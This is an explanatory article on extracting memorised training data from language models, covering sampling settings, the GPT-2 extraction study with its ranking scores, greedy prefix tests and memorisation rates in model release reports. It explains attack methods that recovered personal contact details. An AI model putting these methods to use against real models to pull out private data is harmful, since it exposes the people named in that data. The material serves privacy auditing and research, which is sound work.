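# Extracting Training Data from Language Models: Prompts, Sampling Settings and the Bag of Tricks

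## Memorised text, prompts and sampling settings

Training data extraction means recovering passages from a language model's training text by prompting the model and inspecting its output. A language model is a statistical program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers train it on very large collections of web pages, books and code, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that each word in the collection becomes more probable given the words before it. Most of what the weights store is general, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style, but some is specific enough that the model, given the opening of a particular email or chapter, continues with the rest word for word.

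Whether a model reproduces memorised text in a test depends partly on the prompt and partly on the rule for choosing output from the model's probabilities. Two people can test the same model on the same passage and get opposite results because one sampled the output at random and the other did not.

### From scores to a chosen token

Models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary; Meta's Llama 1 has 32,000 of them. At each position in a text the model outputs one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

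pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which the temperature T changes. At T = 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0 before the softmax, and A's probability rises to 0.867. At T = 2, the distribution flattens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

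| Setting | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p = 0.6, temperature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top-k and top-p rows show truncation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the rest. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it to write stories, drawing each word from the ten most probable, because unrestricted sampling sometimes produced a very unlikely word, and such mistakes were absent from the model's training data. The same paper found that top-k worked much better than beam search (explained below), which tended to return common phrases and repetitive text from the training set, a defect in a story generator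 but useful for extracting training data.

A fixed k fits some contexts badly. After "the capital of France is", one token may hold nearly all the probability, while after "she opened the", hundreds of nouns are reasonable. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them. With p = 0.6, only A is kept in the toy example, so the output is fixed. At temperature 2, A's probability is only 0.506, so B is kept too, and the two are sampled with probabilities 0.622 and 0.378. The order of operations therefore matters. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as temperature first, then truncation, then rescaling.

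*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) proposes a different truncation rule, based on the idea that human speakers avoid words that carry much more or much less information than expected in context. The information content of a token is −ln p, and its average over the distribution is the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p. Typical sampling sorts tokens by the distance between −ln p and H and keeps the closest until their probabilities total at least the threshold. In the toy example, H is 0.83 and the closest token is A, with an information content of 0.41, so a threshold of 0.6 keeps only A, as top-p does.

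Typical sampling and nucleus sampling can differ when the distribution is flatter. Suppose one token has probability 0.3 and seventy others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.58 nats. The surprisal (negative log probability) of the most probable token differs from the entropy by 2.38, and that of each rare token by 1.02. At a threshold of 0.6, typical sampling therefore keeps sixty of the rare tokens and drops the most probable one, while nucleus sampling keeps the most probable token and thirty of the rare ones. The two rules seldom differ on memorised text, because the model usually puts most of its probability on one token and both rules then keep the same tokens.

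All of these rules choose one token at a time without regard to what follows, so they can miss a more probable text. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 or Y with probability 0.4, and the most probable next token has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a two-token text with probability 0.30, although the best text beginning with Y has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends each of them by every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the highest-scoring few; the number kept is the beam width. A width of 2 is enough to find the text beginning with Y. Beam search is still a heuristic, because it can drop a text with improbable early tokens before reaching the probable ones that follow.

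On open-ended prompts, searching for high-probability text does not produce good prose. When Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search with a width of 32 on OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, which reinforces the loop. Anyone using probability-seeking methods to find memorised text has to deal with this kind of repetitive output.

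### The probability of a whole passage

Since the model scores one token at a time, the probability of a passage of n tokens is a product, with each factor conditional on everything before it:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small differences in token probability compound over a passage. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, the passage has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and appears in about three of every five samples. If each token has probability 0.9, the passage has probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and appears in about one of every two hundred.

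Decoding settings act on every factor of this product. Greedy decoding produces both passages every time, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the first choice, so a greedy test cannot tell them apart. Lowering the temperature has a similar but milder effect. If a single rival token holds the other 0.1 at each step, T = 0.5 raises 0.9 to 0.988 and the probability of the whole passage from 0.005 to about 0.54. Truncation can also prevent extraction. If even one token of the passage falls outside the top k, the passage has zero probability, however many samples one draws. Researchers have to find by experiment which settings extract the most training text, and they have done so at length on the GPT-Neo model.

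Perplexity puts the same information on a per-token scale:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a perplexity of 32,000, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The two passages above score 1.01 and 1.11. Perplexity averages over length, so it is convenient for ranking texts of different lengths, but it is a worse guide to exact reproduction. A passage with 49 tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.01 also has a perplexity of about 1.11, yet greedy decoding will almost certainly choose a different token at the improbable one and fail to reproduce the passage every time.

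To test whether a model has memorised a training passage, researchers usually split the passage into a prefix, which they use as the prompt, and a suffix, which the model should produce. Each is often fifty tokens long. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, so it appears in about one output out of seven. The greedy continuation differs from the book by a few edits, so it would fail a test that requires an exact greedy match. The 0.1431 was calculated without sampling, by running the true passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

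### Memorisation, extraction and their neighbours

A model can only memorise text from its training data. A high probability alone does not show that it has memorised a sequence, because any competent model gives "Thursday" a high probability after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a training sequence as memorised when its probability is too high for general predictability to explain. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce a memorised sequence in its output. Some memorised sequences cannot be extracted reliably with any prompt, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the model has not memorised the text.

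For legal purposes, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, reserve "extraction" for cases where a user sets out to obtain the copy, and use "regurgitation" for any exact or near-exact copy in the output, whatever the user wanted. If someone asks for help with a sauce and the model outputs a paragraph from a published cookbook, that is regurgitation but not extraction. They count text as memorised if it can be reconstructed from the model by any means, not only by prompting. They compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans, including some pages that no search will show. They conclude that memorisation happens during training and that regurgitation is only a symptom of it. Whether the model is then legally a copy of the text is a question for the courts. In machine learning, "extraction" depends less on the user's intent and mostly refers to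 what a given procedure can get out of the model.

Definitions of memorisation vary even within machine learning. *Retracing the Past* (2025) lists five formal definitions from earlier work. One depends on how many training documents contain the passage, and another on whether a prompt shorter than the passage can elicit it. Two papers that report different amounts of memorisation may therefore be measuring different things.

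Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data, and it does not require the model to output the text. Liu and colleagues show that resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to extraction, or the reverse. Membership inference depends on how much training raised a text's probability compared with a baseline, whereas extraction depends on the final probability. If training raises an odd string's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, the millionfold increase reveals that the string was in the training data, but the string is still too improbable to appear in a practical number of samples. A famous sentence's probability may rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which reveals little about membership, but the model will then produce the sentence in about half of its attempts.

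Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. The standard of comparison is a retrained reference, a model trained again without the forget set.

Several groups run these measurements, for partly different reasons. Privacy researchers worry about the names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses that *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023) lists among the possible contents of training sets. Even rare leaks matter to them, because someone who obtains a credit card number on the sixth attempt can check elsewhere that it is real. Rights holders want to know whether a model can reproduce their articles and books, and the *New York Times* took this question to court in December 2023. Model developers measure their own products. *Measuring memorization in language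 models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that technical reports for new models, including Gemini, Gemma and Llama, routinely give extraction rates. Auditing software such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) now includes ready-made extraction tests. Researchers who work on unlearning test their methods by trying to extract the passages the model was supposed to forget.

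### What the tester knows and can see

Extraction experiments are either targeted or untargeted. In targeted extraction, the tester has the prefix of a training passage and tries to recover the suffix that followed it. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) defines the task as producing the most probable suffix given the prefix. Nobody can search all possible suffixes, so the tester generates a number of candidates and chooses among them. In untargeted extraction, the tester has no known prefix, and any memorised passage counts as a success. The tester prompts the model with some text, or almost none, generates a great deal of output and tries to pick out the memorised parts. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) calls the targeted task harder because only one answer is right. However, much of what untargeted extraction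 recovers may be of no interest.

Untargeted work also needs a way to confirm that a candidate is training text. Early researchers searched the web by hand. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) instead used models with public training data and looked up each output in a suffix array, an index that finds any string quickly in a collection of trillions of tokens. The extraction itself did not use the training data.

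The method depends heavily on how much of the model the tester can see. When the tester sees only the output text, the main sign of memorisation is repetition. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), which studies models of DNA sequences, flags a continuation as a likely training sequence when the model keeps generating close variants of it. The tester can also estimate a known suffix's probability by counting how often it appears, but this takes many samples. If the probability is 0.01, the tester needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the suffix even once, and thousands for a reliable estimate.

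A tester with access to token probabilities can rank candidates by perplexity or another score and check only the best, which greatly reduces the work. With the weights, the tester can compute the exact probability of any passage under any decoding settings in a single pass. The tester can also use the model's internals to search for prompts, as *Retracing the Past* does to study untargeted extraction.

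Commercial services have been restricting access to log-probabilities and sampling settings. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists a temperature from 0 to 2, a top-p setting and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, but warns that support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though the user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The *Day 0 Support* page for LiteLLM, a similar gateway, says that Claude Fable 5 does not support temperature or top-p either, and that users can no longer write the opening of the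 model's reply for it to continue. Someone testing such a model can do little more than count outputs at the provider's own settings. Experiments that vary the settings and compute exact probabilities therefore rely mostly on models whose weights anyone can download.

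## GPT-2: generating text freely and ranking it

Early work on memorisation in language models often relied on planted text. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted artificial sequences, called canaries, into a training set and measured how strongly the model memorised them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for passages that had entered the training data naturally. They chose GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit. The model and the pages were public, so extraction would expose little that was not already online. OpenAI had never released the training set, so the researchers could not accidentally fit their method to it.

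Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, ranked it by signs of memorisation and checked the top of the ranking. Many researchers expected such a search to find little because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model predicts its training data much better than new text. GPT-2's average error on its training data was only about 10 per cent lower than on new text. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model can still give a few passages an unusually high probability even when the average difference is small.

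### Three ways to generate text

In their first attempt, the researchers drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The prompt contained only a start marker, and they used top-k sampling with k = 40. They hoped that text to which the model assigned a high probability would include memorised text, so they sorted the samples by perplexity and read those with the lowest. They found memorised text, including the whole MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. However, all of it had probably appeared many times in the training data, and several hundred samples were copies of those guidelines.

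To get more variety, they generated a second set of samples with a temperature that starts at 10 and falls to 1 over the first 20 tokens. With the toy logits of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, a temperature of 10 gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, so the opening is close to random. The temperature has to fall because the model would stray from memorised passages if it stayed high. If a token has probability 0.99 and one other token has the rest, a temperature of 10 cuts the 0.99 to 0.61, and the chance of generating fifty such tokens in a row is about 2 in 100 billion.

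Some openings that occur in real documents are so improbable that even a high temperature rarely produces them. For the third set, the researchers therefore took 5 to 10 tokens from web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and let GPT-2 continue with top-k sampling. To limit overlap with the training data, they did not collect pages through Reddit links the way OpenAI had. Some overlap was still possible, but a prompt could supply at most 10 tokens of any passage.

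### Six ways to rank it

Ranking by perplexity alone places repetitive text too high. Each repetition makes the next more likely, so almost every token in a loop such as "I love you. I love you." has a high probability, even if no training document contains the passage. Using GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 1.50 for greedy output and 12.38 for human text. About three quarters of the greedy output had fallen into loops.

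The zlib score corrects for this. zlib is a compression library that shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so its output is very short for a loop and much longer for ordinary prose. The score is

ln(perplexity) / compressed length in bits

and a low value suggests memorisation. (*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* uses the log-likelihood in the numerator, which reverses the sign, so there a high value suggests memorisation.) Here is an example with invented but realistic figures for three samples of 256 tokens:

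| Sample | Perplexity | Compressed length (bits) | Score × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I love you." repeated | 1.5 | 200 | 2.03 |
| Memorised news story | 1.5 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| New prose | 12 | 4,000 | 0.62 |

Perplexity cannot separate the first two samples. The zlib score puts the news story first and the loop last. It works less well on famous text, because zlib doesn't measure how common a document is. A software licence is about as hard to compress as other prose, so it stays near the top of the ranking.

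Reference-model scores use a second language model to deal with famous text. They divide the log of the sample's perplexity under the large GPT-2 by the log of its perplexity under the second model. Ideally, the second model would be trained on different documents, so that it predicted common text well but had not memorised the same rare passages. The researchers instead used the Small and Medium versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 334 million parameters, assuming that smaller models have less capacity to memorise rare text. For example, a licence with a perplexity of 1.5 under the large model and 1.6 under the small one would have a ratio of 0.86. Someone's contact details, with perplexities of 1.5 and 20, would have a ratio of 0.14 and rank higher.

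The lowercase score divides the sample's perplexity by the perplexity of the same text in lower case, so it needs no second model. A model that has memorised a headline has usually memorised its capital letters too, so removing them makes the text much less probable.

The last score, the window score, is the lowest perplexity of any 50 consecutive tokens. It is meant to detect memorised passages surrounded by new text. For example, if 50 consecutive tokens have a perplexity of 1.01 and the other 206 have a perplexity of 7, the whole sample has a perplexity of about 4.8 and does not stand out, but its window score is 1.01.

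### Checking the candidates

The researchers ranked each of the three sets of samples by six scores (perplexity, zlib, lowercase, window and the two reference models), which gave 18 rankings. They picked 100 candidates from the top 1,000 samples in each ranking, half of them from the top 250. They skipped near-duplicates, defined as samples sharing at least half of their three-word sequences.

One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 candidates and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part of it matched a page exactly. A match on the web does not prove that the text was in the training set, so the researchers also sent all the candidates to GPT-2's developers at OpenAI. The developers searched the training data for the three-word sequences in each suspected passage, and the researchers counted the passage as confirmed if all the sequences occurred close together.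 This loose matching allowed for differences in tokenisation, but it could produce false positives and could not find memorised text that the human checkers had missed.

The researchers confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, about a third of the candidates. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates in each ranking were memorised. Some passages appeared in more than one ranking, so the columns add up to more than the totals for distinct passages.

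| Score | Empty prompt | Falling temperature | Web prompt | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 |
| Small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 |
| Medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 |
| Window | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 |
| Lowercase | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 |
| Distinct passages | 191 | 140 | 273 | 604 |

Web prompts did best with every score. The falling temperature produced fewer memorised passages than top-k sampling, even though its text was more varied. With only 100 candidates per ranking, a difference like 67 against 60 could be chance. But perplexity was the worst score for all three ways of generating text, and by a wide margin for top-k sampling and the falling temperature.

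zlib found the most passages, but many were of little interest. They included 40 pieces of news and 31 licences or similar notices, and only one random-looking string of the kind used for identifiers and keys. The Small and Medium reference models found 13 and 10 such strings. Someone auditing a model for private data might therefore prefer a reference-model score even though its total is lower.

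### The personal data

Of the 604 passages, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Another 15 contained usernames that did not appear to be tied to a real name. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), written by some of the same researchers, reports that about 13 per cent of the passages contained names or contact information. In one case GPT-2 produced a man's name, work address, email address, phone number and fax number, all correct. The researchers masked his details and got his permission before using the example.

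All of this was already on the web, so no secrets leaked in the strict sense. The researchers were concerned that GPT-2 had separated the information from its original context. The man had posted his details as a contact for a software project, and a customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 might give them to anyone. GPT-2 also combined memorised fragments into false statements. One sample described a real murder but named the victim of an unrelated crime as the killer. Another was an invented chat between real users. Wallace and colleagues could find these users' names in only two places on the web, both leaked private logs. Some memorised pages had since disappeared from their original sites, so deleting a page does not remove it from a model that has memorised it.

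### Passages from a single document

A contact list and a software licence both count towards the 604, although only one of them raises a privacy problem. To separate such cases, Carlini and colleagues defined k-eidetic memorisation, after the term for photographic memory. (This k has nothing to do with the k in top-k sampling.) The definition has two conditions:

- The string is extractable, which means that for some prompt it is the model's most probable continuation of that length. In practice, the output of an ordinary decoding method is enough.
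- At most k training documents contain the string.

Taken literally, the first condition also covers prompts that ask the model to repeat a given sentence. Cooper and colleagues note that the 2020 paper simply disallowed such prompts.

A low k matters more because it ties the output to a particular source. Thousands of pages contain the MIT licence, and its authors want people to copy it, so extracting it reveals almost nothing about any one page. If only one page contains a phone number, the model must have learned the number from that page, and the number's owner had little reason to expect it to appear elsewhere.

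However, k counts documents, not occurrences, so a string with k = 1 can still appear many times in the training data. The paper lists nine random-looking strings that each came from a single document but occurred between 10 and 311 times within it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over the data, so even the least repeated of the nine came up roughly 120 times during training. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, notes that personal data found in only one document was usually repeated within it too.

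The researchers used a page on the text-sharing site Pastebin to test how often text must be repeated for GPT-2 to memorize it. The page contained many Reddit links, some repeated hundreds of times and others only a few. They prompted the model with the opening that the links shared and drew 10,000 samples. The paper lists thirteen of the links. The largest GPT-2 model produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The Medium model produced four and the Small model none. When the researchers added the first six characters of each link's identifier to the prompt and switched to beam search, the Medium model produced four more and the Small model produced one, the link that occurred 359 times. This was a small test on one unusual page, so 33 is not a general threshold.

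Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, attribute most of the method's success to repeated text. They used models with public training data, so they could count the copies of each passage. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. For passages that occurred once, the zlib, lowercase and reference-model scores separated training text from new text little better than chance. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 new samples, the reference-model score still caught 10 per cent of these single-copy passages and up to 60 per cent of heavily repeated ones. A model trained on deduplicated data generated about a twentieth as much training text.

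### How much GPT-2 memorised in total

The study does not show how much of its training data GPT-2 memorised. The one-third success rate applies to candidates the researchers had selected because they looked memorised. They checked 1,800 of 600,000 samples and confirmed 604 memorised passages, so at least 0.1 per cent of the samples contained memorised text, and the true figure may be much higher. Carlini says the need for manual checking limited the total.

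Later papers give the result as a share of the training set, but their figures differ. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.00000015 per cent, while *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* gives about 0.00001 per cent, about 67 times as much. I would not use either as an estimate of total memorisation, since both are lower bounds, limited by how much text people had time to check.

 

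*Scalable Extraction* replaced the manual step with an automatic search of nine terabytes of web text. It found 165,628 distinct memorised strings of 50 tokens in a billion tokens generated by GPT-2. This count is not comparable with 604 because the strings can overlap, so a single memorised passage of 256 tokens contains 207 of them. From this and similar runs on other models, the paper concluded that the earlier method had been producing far more training text than anyone had been able to verify.

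The choice of prompt also limits what free generation can find. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with 25 correct digits of pi under greedy decoding and 500 under a method similar to beam search. Given "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799 with greedy decoding. Similarly, GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised passages the study found with web prompts when given only the original prompt of 5 to 10 tokens, but it did reproduce nearly all of them when the prompt included all the text that came before the passage in the original sample. A tester without the training data has to come across such a prompt by luck, and will miss memorised passages that need a long and specific one.

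## The greedy prefix test

A tester who has the training data does not need to search for prompts, because the text just before a passage is a good prompt for it. In the test based on this, known as discoverable extraction, the tester samples training passages, prompts the model with only the prefix of each, and decodes greedily. Extraction succeeds only if the output exactly matches the whole suffix, which is usually 50 tokens long.

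The extraction rate is the share of prefixes for which extraction succeeds. The test needs only one output per passage and no ranking or web search, because the tester already knows the correct continuation. It is mainly used for auditing and is a poor model of an attack, since someone who has the prefix of a training document often has the rest too.

Two parts of the test go back to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which treated a string of 50 tokens as long enough to count as a duplicate and prompted models with the openings of training documents. It used 32-token prompts and top-k sampling, and had a looser criterion for success, accepting any continuation with an edit similarity above 0.8 (one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text). When a document had near-duplicates in the training data, the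 paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model reproduced its continuation more than 40 per cent of the time.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues set a strict test. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model outputs s when it receives p and decodes greedily. Because p must come from the training data, the definition doesn't need a separate ban on prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Cooper and colleagues show that success with such prompts is not evidence of memorisation. When they put the target text in the prompt, OLMo 2 repeated 70.1 per cent of Wikipedia openings from its training data and 70.6 per cent of openings from after its training cutoff.

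### Model size, repetition and prefix length

Carlini and colleagues tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The models' training set, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code. Testing all of it would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers tested a sample. Because a uniform sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, they sorted sequences into narrow bands by number of copies (such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861) and drew 1,000 from each band for every length from 50 to 500 tokens, in steps of 50. This gave about 500,000 sequences. The last 50 tokens of each sequence were the suffix, and the rest were the prefix.

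Repeated text is far more common in this sample than in the Pile. The percentages below are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how much of the Pile a model has memorised.

**Model size.** The extraction rate rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, an almost exactly log-linear relationship across the four models. Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, so the researchers gave the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the sequences, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent, so most of the effect is memorisation.

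The larger models memorised most of what the smaller ones did, plus more. In one comparison, the largest model reproduced 14,792 sequences, including all but 293 of the 4,812 that the smallest reproduced. One of the 293 was a conference notice that broke off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while the two largest corrected it, which counts as a failure to extract under this test.

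**Repetition.** The rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a string in the training data. The models rarely reproduced strings with only a few copies, though they did reproduce some that occurred twice. With 150-token prefixes, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6 per cent of the sequences that occurred 100 times.

The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of the suffixes when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65 per cent when given 450. To check whether longer passages were simply easier to memorise, Carlini and colleagues compared passages of different lengths at the same prefix length and found no real difference.

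Some of the increase probably doesn't come from memorisation, because a longer prefix makes any text easier to predict. On a random sample of the Pile, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950 tokens of prefix as with 50. But a long prefix cannot make a model produce text that it has not memorised and could not guess. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes this point in response to the worry that a tester could "extract" anything by making the prompt long enough.

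The random sample also gives a better idea of absolute rates. With 950-token prefixes, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 7 per cent of suffixes, the smallest reproduced 4 per cent, and GPT-2 reproduced 2 per cent. Across all prefix lengths, the researchers estimated that at least 1 per cent of the Pile was extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2. The gap between 7 per cent and 65 per cent for the same model comes mostly from how the researchers chose the passages, so an extraction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the sample was drawn.

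Replacing greedy decoding with beam search at a width of 100 raised the rate by just under 2 points on average, less than one might expect. The researchers did not try random sampling, which can produce suffixes that a single greedy output misses. The exact-match rule had a larger effect, because a prefix can occur in several documents with different continuations. In one comparison, 15.8 per cent of outputs for sequences with 100 copies matched the expected suffix, but 32.6 per cent occurred somewhere in the Pile.

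### Where the three relationships weaken

Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests on other model families. The effect of size held up within each family, but memorisation varied so much between families that size alone cannot predict a model's extraction rate. OPT is a family of models trained on deduplicated data that overlaps with the Pile. Its 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. The cause may be careful deduplication or the small differences between the datasets, but the researchers could not tell which without OPT's training data.

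The effect of repetition was less regular too. Google's T5 models learn to fill in missing tokens, so the researchers removed 15 per cent of each sequence and required the model to restore every missing token. Sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times were easier to restore than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The first group consisted mainly of white space, which is easy to predict, so the test was partly measuring predictability here.

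Removing duplicates before training cut the rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help for sequences with several hundred copies, perhaps because the filter missed copies that differed slightly.

### Memorisation rates in release reports

The test is easy for developers to run because they have both the model and its training data, which helps explain why release reports so often include it. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of Google models with downloadable weights, cites earlier audits going back to Google's PaLM in 2022, including an audit of Meta's Llama 3.

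For Gemma 3, Google sampled passages across its training corpora and used 50-token prefixes and suffixes. Its "memorization rate" includes both exact continuations, in which every token matches, and approximate ones, which are within an edit distance of 10 per cent, or about five edits in 50 tokens. Hayes and colleagues define a similar tolerance for repeated sampling. Approximate matches were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so the strict test would have missed most of what Google counted. Google's report gives the rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart. They are much lower than for earlier models, with little difference between the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions and a lower rate for the 1-billion one.

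Google also ran a detector for personal information over the memorised outputs and found none. The detector is designed to over-flag, which makes this result more convincing. However, the result covers only outputs extracted with 50-token prefixes, and Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that longer prefixes would extract more memorised text.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses the same kind of rate for Google's commercial models, again on a logarithmic chart. The Gemini 2 models memorised less than their predecessors, and a larger share of what they memorised was approximate. Google again found no personal information in the memorised text.

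The lowest result comes from *VaultGemma* (2025), on a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy. This method caps the effect of each training sequence, here 1,024 tokens long, on every update and adds random noise. Google tested roughly a million passages and found no exact or approximate matches, although Gemma 2, trained on the same data, did show memorisation. If the passages were independent draws, zero matches in a million would put the true rate below about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The formal guarantee treats each copy of a repeated sequence separately, so it is weaker for text that occurs many times. The training method also reduces the model's performance on standard benchmarks, to about the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

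*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the newest in the series, gives no rate. It mentions only that Google filtered the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation". Filtering may well work, but without a rate, nobody outside Google can compare Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 on the same terms.

Only research papers give actual percentages from 2026. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tests two open models, Comma and DFM, with about 1,000 training prefixes per corpus and ten sampled outputs per prefix. An output succeeds if it reproduces the true next 50 tokens, ignoring differences in white space. On the corpus used for both models, 2.15 per cent of Comma's outputs and 1.93 per cent of DFM's succeeded. At least one of the ten outputs succeeded for 3.1 per cent of prefixes with Comma and 2.9 per cent with DFM. These figures are not comparable with Google's, which come from one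 output per passage and include approximate matches.

### Putting a document before the prefix

All of these tests give the model only a prefix. In practice, a prompt often contains other text. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program searches a document collection and puts what it finds in front of the user's question. Such context might reduce memorised output by giving the model something else to draw on.

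In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Falcon with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 50,000 passages at random from the Pile's web pages and used prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens with 32-token suffixes. They scored each suffix after the prefix alone, after the prefix preceded by the most closely related document in a collection of 67,655, and after the prefix preceded by the least related one.

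Satvaty and colleagues computed the probability of the true suffix instead of decoding greedily, and called the suffix exposed if its probability was above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. This threshold is so low that a suffix just above it would need about six million samples to have an even chance of appearing. They chose it because they were interested in borderline cases, and the overall pattern was similar for thresholds from e⁻²² to e⁻¹⁰.

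The table compares the prefix alone with the prefix after a related document. The last three columns follow from the totals and overlaps the paper reports.

| Model | Prefix tokens | Exposed alone | Exposed with document | Both | Lost | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| | 64 | 384 | 387 | 361 | 23 | 26 |
| | 128 | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
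| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 74 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| | 64 | 325 | 317 | 293 | 32 | 24 |
| | 128 | 582 | 592 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| | 64 | 285 | 279 | 268 | 17 | 11 |
| | 128 | 571 | 567 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

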